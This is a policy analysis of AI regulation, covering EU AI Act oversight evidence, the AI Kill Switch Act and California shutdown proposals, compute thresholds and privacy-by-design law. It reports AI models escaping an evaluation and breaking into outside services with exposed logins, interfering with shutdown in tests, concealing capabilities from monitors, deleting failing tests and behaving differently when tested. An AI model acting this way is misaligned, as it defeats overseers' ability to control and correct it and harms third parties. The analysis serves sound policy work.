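Supporters of the Act can point to the simplified paperwork and lower fines for smaller firms. They can also argue that some of the cost comes from the missing standards, since firms have to pay lawyers and engineers to guess what the law requires. The Omnibus preamble attributes a burden "heavier than expected" to the delays. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mainly provided more time. This seems largely right for the hiring tool, because its logging, oversight and accuracy requirements have barely changed.

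Critics also object that the requirements are vague. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions of Articles 15 and 55. Defenders usually reply that general wording can outlast changes in technology while standards supply the detail. This is a reasonable division, but it depends on the standards existing. Even then, some of the missing detail is not technical. For example, the Act does not specify how large a difference in shortlisting rates between men and women is too large, and a committee of engineers has no special authority to decide that.

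The evidence on human oversight is more troubling, because oversight is meant to catch what the other controls miss. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 528 people screened job applicants using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. They were not professional recruiters filling their own vacancies, so the figure may not apply exactly to real hiring.

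Experience seems to help people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to prevent many errors. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and under half when it was wrong.

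The Act anticipates this problem, which it calls automation bias. But Article 14 only requires the vendor to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, and someone can know about a bias and still have it. Article 26 also requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Logs could show whether these people ever disagree with the tool, but only if the logs record more than system events. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for this, because many failures arise in how people delegate to a system and oversee it.

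The best response to the evidence is probably to test the overseer and the tool together. A vendor could insert deliberately bad rankings into a trial and count how many the recruiters correct. Article 9's testing duty allows this, and a harmonised standard could require it. If recruiters corrected only a fifth of the bad rankings, the vendor could not reasonably count their review as an effective safeguard.

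The last objection concerns who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman has also received a complaint about the committee's mix of experts and the transparency of the process. Firms benefit from standards that describe what they already do, and civil society groups can rarely spare someone for years of technical meetings.

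Industry participation is hard to avoid, since companies employ many of the people who know how to build and test these systems. As safeguards, the enquiry is open to outside comment, and the Commission reviews each standard before citing it. But when CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote under the fast procedure, they leave the enquiry comments for the next version, so a standard may be published with a serious gap that a commenter has already pointed out. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus. The Commission's review is then the main check, and the Commission will be under pressure to approve whatever is ready before December 2027.

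## Shutdown requirements and capability limits

The EU AI Act requires a way to halt a high-risk hiring tool, but not the general-purpose model it may run on. American legislators have been trying since 2024 to require a way to halt the largest models. Some also want to limit how capable models may become or how fast developers may improve them.

### From SB 1047 to the AI Kill Switch Act

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers of very large models to be able, before they began training, to "promptly enact a full shutdown," according to the digest on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation. A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy and modified version that the developer controlled. Companies that publish model weights would therefore not have had to stop copies on other people's computers. From 2026,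 developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main objection was that it selected models by size and cost, which he argued would burden harmless uses of large models and miss small models that were dangerous. He asked for rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". SB 53, the narrower law he signed a year later, relies on published plans and has no shutdown requirement.

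The idea reached Congress in July 2026 as the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrived in January.

### What the bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge, acting through its cybersecurity agency. A company would have duties under the bill if two things were true:

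- it operated an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices;
- it offered that system to others through a hosted service or programming interface and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

The bill does not make clear whether the revenue test applies to each model separately or to all of a company's large AI systems together. If it applies to each model, every new model would be exempt until the January after its release at the earliest. A model released in March 2027, for example, will have earned nothing in 2026. The sponsors probably meant the test to cover a company's systems together. The department could clarify this when it updates both definitions, which the bill requires it to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

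Within the same 90 days the department would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department has identified as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not make clear what "shut down" adds to stopping inference, since a model that produces no output cannot do anything. The term might include stopping a model's training, which SB 1047 covered explicitly. This bill sets no time limit for a shutdown and requires no drill. The department would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so companies might have to comply with the mandatory rule for three months before they saw any guidance.

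The department must consider a graduated set of responses when it writes the rule. A developer could slow a model down, restrict access to it, reduce its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. For instance, if a model began breaking into water utilities, the developer might turn off its ability to run code but let it keep answering questions. People are more likely to use a control in time if it doesn't cut off every customer.

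The bill calls the events that trigger its emergency powers "covered incidents". Outside structured testing, there are four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
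- it enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which means pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The loss-of-control category is very wide. A coding agent that deletes a failing test when its user wanted it to fix the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and a literal reading could overwhelm the department with such reports. The bill lists more serious incidents, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism or gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights, but only as examples.

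The Secretary of Homeland Security may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after determining that an incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the weights and activity data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means.

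A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill does not set an expiration date for orders.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher fine would cost it almost 15 times that. A company earning $50 billion a year would lose only about 15% of its daily revenue, and might decide to keep a valuable model running for a few more days. The department's power to ask the Attorney General to seek a court order may therefore be more useful than the fine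 against the biggest companies.

### Whether the bill covers the July 2026 breach

The bill may not cover the Hugging Face breach that its sponsors cited. It excludes structured testing, and OpenAI said the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast adds that the model was unreleased, whereas the bill is aimed at systems that companies offer to others. It is also unclear which of the four kinds of incident the breach would be.

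| Question | Reading that excludes the breach | Reading that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Can an unreleased model count? | Only systems offered to others count | A company that sells one large system has duties for all its large systems |
| Was this structured testing? | Everything that follows from a test is part of the test | The test ended at the edge of the controlled environment |
| Was there a covered incident? | The models pursued the goal they had been given, by bad means | Breaking into another company was a goal nobody intended |

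The model's unreleased status is probably the smallest obstacle to applying the shutdown duty. The bill defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing power behind it. The definition of a covered company does include offering a system to others, but OpenAI would presumably meet that definition through the models behind ChatGPT. The shutdown duty then applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which can include a model that only employees have used.

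The testing exclusion is harder to overcome. The bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions. Hugging Face's production systems were real and OpenAI did not control them, so the break-in itself was not red-teaming. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and OpenAI could argue that its models were still working on the test when they broke in.

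The breach does not fit the list of incidents very well either. The damage was far below $100 million and nobody died. Escaping confinement is probably best seen as a separate, unintended goal, particularly since the bill lists altering safety restrictions without authorisation as an example of lost control, but one could also say that the models pursued the intended goal in a way nobody wanted. The bill covers the case that made it seem urgent only if all three questions are resolved in favour of coverage.

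The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers need to test whether a model will resist a shutdown instruction, and they would run fewer such tests if every bad result meant a report to the government and a possible order. A short amendment could keep that protection and still cover what happened in July by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects a computer or person outside the test environment.

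Even with that amendment, a shutdown capability might have made little difference in July. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece arguing for the bill, OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. OpenAI was running the models itself, so it could presumably have stopped them at any time if it had known what they were doing. Better monitoring would have helped more than a shutdown capability, but the bill does not directly require monitoring.

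### California's second attempt

On 18 September 2026, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order imposed no requirements on developers, but gave a state agency until 16 November to assess several possible changes to the law. One was a "kill switch" for frontier models, with independent verification organisations (certified outside bodies that check AI systems for safety risks) confirming on an ongoing basis that it worked. Another was widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover the recent losses of control.

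The agency consulted four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them, the main recommendations are that:

- the state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies;
- companies should undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
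- companies should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models;
- the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These proposals fit the July breach better than the federal bill does. Oversight during development would cover unreleased models, and the governor had asked for incident definitions that included the recent cases. Verification also addresses a weakness in the federal bill, which requires the department to check a company's compliance only after ordering a shutdown. A switch can stop working because an engineer changed a login system a month earlier, and without prior checks the failure might not be discovered until an emergency.

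Baseline standards for "all AI companies" and emergency orders would require a much larger regulatory programme. The standards would avoid the arbitrary size limit that Newsom criticised in 2024, but they could also apply to a five-person start-up, depending on how demanding they are. The legislature would have to decide how demanding to make them, define an emergency, choose who can issue an order and provide an appeal. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

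### Whether a shutdown can work

The best evidence that a developer can switch off a major model dates from five weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

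This was close to the easiest possible case because Anthropic had the only authorised copies of the weights, knew where they were running and needed only to stop serving customers. The letter required it to stop foreign employees from using the models, but other employees could continue.

A model is harder to shut down when copies of it run in many data centres, some owned by cloud companies. The developer needs an up-to-date record of where every copy is and a way to stop each one without asking permission. Commercial tools already do part of this for agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). MuleSoft promises that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But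 an agent may also find credentials its owner never gave it. In July, OpenAI's models used exposed logins to enter at least four outside services.

Stopping inference would prevent such an agent from doing anything new, but ordinary programs it had already installed on other people's machines would keep running, and data it had taken would not be recovered. The model must also be unable to tamper with the switch. An op-ed opposing the bill, the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), begins with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. The op-ed treats this as science fiction, but it fairly describes what a badly designed switch would allow. Researchers have seen some advanced models interfere with shutdown in tests, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response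 for AI Loss of Control Incidents* includes self-preservation among the warning signs.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall downloaded copies, so even a government with the legal authority to halt the model may find the capability already "out in the wild", as TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* puts it. The federal bill may not apply to a company that only publishes weights, because it is unclear whether a download counts as a "hosted service, or other similar mechanism". A cloud company that sold access to the same model could be covered, but stopping its copies would leave all the others running. A government that wants to control an open-weight model therefore has to act before the weights are published.

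Hardware could in principle extend a shutdown to downloaded or stolen copies of a model. Axios reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence. An agency could stop a model by refusing to renew the licences of the chips running it. This would not cover chips already in use, and anyone who controlled or hacked the licensing system could also stop lawful work.

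A shutdown can also hurt people who rely on the model. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, argues that the June order was meant to stop cyberattacks but harmed defenders using the models to protect their systems. A hospital or power company could fare even worse. The federal bill addresses this by requiring the department to consider backups and the risk to critical infrastructure. Falling back on an earlier version is probably the most practical of these measures, provided the developer keeps that version ready and it doesn't have the same fault.

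### Who may give the order

The June order also shows how an official could misuse a shutdown power. According to Rozenshtein, the Commerce Department most likely relied on export control law, which lets it impose a licence requirement by letter, without public notice or comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the law unprecedented.

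The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the order. The government lifted it after several weeks. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but calls the letter "standardless", which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the government was protecting the public or punishing a company it disliked.

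The AI Kill Switch Act would be a considerable improvement because it requires a defined incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress, and allows an appeal to a court. It probably would not have authorised the June order, since the dispute was about what users might do with the model and nobody had identified a covered incident. But it would not have prevented the order, because it leaves export control law unchanged.

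The bill still lets one political appointee both issue an order and decide the first appeal against it. The definition of loss of control is loose enough that the appointee could find an incident in almost any widely used model. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that current proposals are dangerously unclear about who can order a shutdown, what it would turn off and when it is justified.

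Supporters of a government switch reply that companies can't be relied on to act in time. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, points out that a developer who notices a serious problem in a competitor's system could take hours or days to reach and persuade the right people. A government could stop several companies' systems at once. This is a strong argument for being able to act quickly, but it doesn't require the order to last. An order could, for instance, lapse after a week unless a court or an independent technical panel renewed it. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar limit on government power, which would let a government block models that outside assessors had found too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism.

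Another problem with a California power is that two governments could give orders about the same model. A developer may be unable to separate Californian users from everyone else, so an emergency order from the state could have worldwide effect, as the June order did.

### Bans and caps

A shutdown requirement allows a developer to build any model it can shut down, while a capability limit prohibits some models, or slows their development, however good the controls are. The EU's new ban on certain image generators is a narrow example of a capability limit, and a regulator can check compliance by prompting the generator for a prohibited image.

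Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a much broader bill, which would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. The argument for banning it in advance is that such a system might resist being switched off, and that nobody would be left to compensate after a catastrophe that killed everyone. If both premises are true, neither a shutdown requirement nor liability is an adequate substitute for a ban. Half of American adults want AI development paused, according to a poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite.

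Critics can object that a pause would delay medical and scientific benefits, and that other countries might not join it. Nobody can test a model for superintelligence before it exists, so a ban needs an earlier warning threshold that officials can measure, such as computing power, a test score or the share of research done by AI.

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker introduced in December. The bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement. It targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

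A cap set as a share of a company's computing power is easier to keep up to date than a fixed amount, but the amount it allows grows with the company. Under a 10% cap, a laboratory that doubled its total computing power could double its work on self-improvement and still comply. The state would also have to decide what counts as self-improvement. An agent that designs the next model on its own clearly should count, but it is less obvious whether an agent that fixes a bug in the training code for a human researcher should.

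Measurement may be an even bigger problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually good access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic had removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative. A state office setting quarterly caps would need better data and a legal right to obtain it.

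### Compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, meaning basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Developers may exceed either threshold but then have extra duties.

Legislators chose compute for good reasons. For years, models trained with more compute were usually more capable. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so they have time to prepare for the rules. A model also cannot change the figure by behaving differently when it recognises a test.

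A disclosure in December 2026 cast doubt on the link between compute and capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations, and many used considerably less. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that people usually overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to a Chinese technology report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figures include the later stages of training as well as the first, as backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). SB 53 also counts those stages, so Anthropic's figures and the statute's threshold are roughly comparable.

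Anthropic may still be subject to SB 53. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. A company with revenue above $500 million must write a plan if it has even one such model, but the plan has to cover only its models above that threshold. Anthropic could therefore release a model below the threshold that outperformed every competitor, and the law would not require it to explain how it had managed that model's risks. The EU's lower threshold is more likely to include such models, and the European Commission can also designate models below it.

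The problem will get worse as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and efficiency triples every year. A developer could reach the same capability with 10²⁶ operations after one year and about 3 × 10²⁵ after two, which is well below California's line. After four years, it would take about 4 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's line as well. To keep covering that capability, a regulator would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year.

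A computing-power threshold meant to cover all models above a fixed level of capability might need to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach that level with less computing power. A regulator who wanted to cover only the most advanced models of the day might need to raise the threshold instead, because developers also keep buying more computing power. Legislators often want a single number for both purposes, but no fixed number can serve either for long, and a falling threshold would eventually cover hundreds of small developers.

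The same trend is worse for a cap than for a reporting duty. A pause enforced by inspecting large data centres would fail if a secret project could train a comparable model in a small one. backslashN thought Anthropic's figures were "really bad news" for international agreements of this kind. Nesov was less worried because the most dangerous capabilities may still need a lot of compute.

### Alternatives to counting operations

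The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars of computing power, which doesn't avoid the problem. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. Some of the Claude models that Anthropic described could fall below that threshold too. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so the threshold rises even though efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. The bill's wording reduces the problem a little, because computing power used to "develop" a system could include experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run.

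Revenue is the easiest figure to check, since companies already have to account for it. It also identifies the firms that can afford compliance and whose products many people use. But it is a poor measure of how dangerous a firm's models are. A laboratory that keeps its best model for internal use may earn nothing from it, and a well-funded newcomer can train a powerful model a year or more before it has significant sales.

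OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Laboratories would agree not to go below a given loss until they could monitor and understand their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Developers can change the figure by training or measuring differently. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

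Kaplan's figures are evidence of the first drawback. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored higher, at 149.

Measuring capability directly comes closest to what the public cares about. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that, two days before the June letter, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate those risks. But tests happen after at least some training, and models may behave differently when they detect a test. A capability threshold alone is also circular, because a developer has to test its model to find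 out whether the law requires testing. A compute or spending threshold could solve this by determining which developers must run the tests, and the results could then determine their other obligations.

The other option is to regulate the firm. A law could cover the few companies that spend the most on AI research and impose duties on everything they build, including small models, modified models and models used only inside the company. This would avoid two of the three disputes about the July breach, since it would no longer matter whether the company had released the model or was still testing it. The regulator could also ask about things that can't be learned from any one model's compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three of these, which are how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's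 agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

Regulating the firm is probably the best basis for shutdown duties, because a developer needs much the same monitoring, records and emergency staff for every model it runs. This approach would work less well against a small company that adapted a powerful open-weight model for a dangerous use. The regulator would need the power to add such a company to the list of regulated firms once tests or an incident had revealed the danger, and by then someone might already have been hurt. The duty of care in negligence law applies to developers whatever their size, revenue or use of compute, so it does not depend on such a list.

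## Privacy by design as a test of vague design duties

A legislature can also write something like negligence law's duty of care into a rule that applies before any harm occurs. The EU did this for privacy in 2016, when it required organisations to design data protection into their systems without specifying how. The duty applies to organisations of any size, using any technology, so its record gives some idea of how an equally broad duty to design AI safely might work.

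### From seven principles to Article 25

The idea comes from Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of the Canadian province of Ontario, who developed it in the 1990s. Cavoukian, in *Privacy by Design*, sets out seven principles:

1. Prevent privacy problems instead of waiting to remedy them.
2. Make the most private setting the default.
3. Build privacy into a system rather than adding it afterwards.
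4. Look for designs that serve privacy and other goals together.
5. Protect data from collection to destruction.
6. Keep practices open to outside checks.
7. Put the user's interests first.

Privacy by design, as Cavoukian describes it, comes "before-the-fact, not after". Engineers can apply her principle about defaults almost as written. Her principle about serving all goals together is harder to apply because she treats trade-offs as often unnecessary, and some are real. For example, a messaging app that finds a user's friends has to process the phone numbers of people who never signed up.

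Cavoukian wanted firms to meet standards generally higher than the law required. The EU turned privacy by design into law in Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must adopt "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put the GDPR's principles into practice, such as collecting no more data than necessary. The controller takes into account the state of the art, the cost, the kind of processing and the risks to people (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). Violating this duty can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

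The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) that a measure is appropriate if it is effective for the processing in question. Article 25 doesn't require any particular measure, so it could be an advanced technology or basic staff training. The controller must be able to show that its choice works, for example with error rates or a fall in complaints, or at least explain why it expected the choice to work. It may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but cost doesn't excuse having no effective measure. A measure that was once good enough can become inadequate as technology advances.

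The "by default" duty is more definite. Unless the user chooses otherwise, the controller may collect, use, keep and share only the data it needs for a stated purpose. It may not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention". A regulator can check much of this by creating an account and looking at the settings.

The guidelines put so much weight on effectiveness that a regulator could treat any measure that failed as a breach, even if it was a sensible choice at the time. Article 25 would then resemble strict liability, with fines instead of damages. If the regulator asked only whether the choice was sensible, the standard would be closer to negligence. Another problem is that Article 25 doesn't bind software makers unless they are controllers. A clinic that buys a patient database is responsible for its design, even though the supplier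 made nearly all the design choices. An AI law that put design duties only on deployers would have the same gap.

### Three Irish decisions

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator has decided several of the biggest cases under Article 25.

One case concerned tools on Facebook and Instagram that helped users find people they knew. Someone could upload a list of phone numbers and see which accounts matched. Scrapers used this to compile a dataset covering 533 million people in 106 countries, according to Eurasia Review's *Meta Sanctioned With €265m Over Data Scraping Practices*. The Data Protection Commission (2022) fined Meta €265 million and ordered it to take specific remedial measures within a set time, as ITPro's *"Unacceptable" data scraping lands Meta a £228m data protection fine* reported. Facebook said it had fixed the vulnerability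 in August 2019, about 20 months before the inquiry opened.

In September 2023 the same regulator fined TikTok €345 million, partly for breaches of Article 25. In the second half of 2020, TikTok had made the accounts of users under 18 public by default, so anyone could see what a 13-year-old posted. Its "Family Pairing" feature also let an adult link to a child's account without verifying that the adult was a parent or guardian. The regulator gave TikTok three months to comply, but TikTok had already made accounts for under-16s private by default in January 2021.

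The third case arose from a combination of Facebook features. "View As" let users see their own page as another person would. From July 2017, a new video uploader could appear inside that view and generate a digital key to the other person's account. In September 2018, attackers used such keys to reach about 29 million accounts, and Facebook disabled the feature within days of discovering the attack. In December 2024, the Data Protection Commission fined Meta €251 million, including €240 million for breaches of Article 25. It also issued reprimands but did not order a design change, because the flaw had been removed long before.

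Article 25 is an ex ante rule, but in all three cases the regulator acted after the exposure and after the company had changed the product. The fine for the "View As" attack came more than six years after the attack. A large fine can still make other companies more careful, but these cases are poor evidence that the regulator changed the designs it penalized.

Studies of whether products changed also have mixed results. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the GDPR took effect, and reported in 2021 that the presence of third-party trackers had changed little. The United Kingdom's children's code, which spells out 15 standards for online services, may have had more effect. Steve Wood, a former deputy head of the UK privacy regulator, counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety announced by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between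 2017 and 2024. The number peaked at 42 in 2021, the year companies had to start complying with the code. The changes included private accounts by default and limits on targeted advertising. Other pressures on the companies were growing that year, so the code was probably not the only cause.

### Whether engineers can use a duty this broad

In *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017), Bygrave found Article 25 a considerable improvement on earlier EU law but objected that it was unclear about methods, was not addressed directly to the engineers who build systems, and gave firms too little incentive. Ira Rubinstein and Nathaniel Good made the related argument in *The Trouble with Article 25* (2020) that regulators should tie the duty to established privacy engineering, such as techniques that let a company compute a result without seeing each person's data.

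The TikTok case supports the complaint about clarity. The EDPB had serious doubts about how TikTok kept out children under 13, but concluded that it did not have enough information, particularly about the state of the art, to decide whether the age checks breached Article 25. An engineer in 2020 would have struggled to judge what the state of the art required, given that Europe's privacy regulators could not tell three years later.

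But clearer rules would solve only part of the problem. In a 2013 study, Rubinstein and Good examined ten privacy incidents at Google and Facebook and concluded that known engineering and usability practices might have prevented all ten. The right practice is easier to identify after an incident than before, but they thought the main obstacle was that business interests overrode privacy.

Woodrow Hartzog's *Privacy's Blueprint* (2018) gives the best-known defence of regulating design anyway. Hartzog argues that design is never neutral, because it shapes what people expect and makes some actions easier than others. If an app shows a large "share" button and hides the privacy setting four menus down, most users will share, whatever the written policy allows. A law that regulates only policies and consent leaves the company in control of design, which influences people most. Hartzog wants the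 law to limit deceptive, abusive and dangerous design while leaving many details to firms. Hartzog's argument is a good reason to regulate design, but it doesn't settle how precise the rules should be, which is mostly what Rubinstein and Good criticise.

### California's design code in court

The First Amendment to the US Constitution further limits legislators by restricting laws that regulate speech. The most informative test so far is California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the act took effect.

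The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has ruled on the act twice, each time on whether to block it while the case continues. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a requirement that companies write reports assessing risks to children, including the risk of seeing harmful material, and reduce those risks. A company could not write the report without judging content, although California had presented the requirement as a rule about managing data. The ACLU of Northern California welcomed the ruling in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions* as a defence against private censorship on the state's behalf.

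The Ninth Circuit's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), decided on 12 March, explains how a court tells a design rule from a speech rule. The court first considers whether the law affects protected expression, either by regulating conduct with a significant expressive element or by singling out people engaged in expression. If it does, the court considers whether the law depends on what the speech is about. If so, the law must pass "strict scrutiny", which few laws survive because the state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that affects speech regardless of content faces an easier test.

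The court revived the requirement to estimate users' ages, partly because a company could avoid it by giving everyone the privacy protections meant for children. It also refused to block the whole act. NetChoice had challenged every application of the act, so it needed to show how the act would affect ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps as well as social media, and it had not. A single company with better evidence about its own service could still win.

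California lost on the act's vaguest provisions. These restricted uses of children's data and manipulative interfaces, known as "dark patterns", that were "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being or not in "the best interests of children". The court thought the first phrase might cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings, and that a company with millions of young users could be liable if one of them reacted badly. Family courts apply "best interests" without much trouble, but they do so for one child with a full set of facts, whereas the act required companies to decide in advance what was best for every child who might use a product.

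The ruling took effect on 3 April. *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (Pozza, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies must now give children high-privacy settings by default, limit the collection of precise location data and show children an obvious signal when someone is tracking them. The default-settings rule now in force still has an exception based on the "best interests of children", a phrase the court rejected elsewhere.

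Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling weakens design codes. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that other states' codes use the same vague terms and may now be open to challenge. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the act, argues in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina don't use those terms, and that California could remove them while keeping the substance of its rules. That seems right for "best interests", which appears only in exceptions. Removing "materially detrimental" would be harder because it defines the harm that some provisions prohibit.

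### What this means for chatbots

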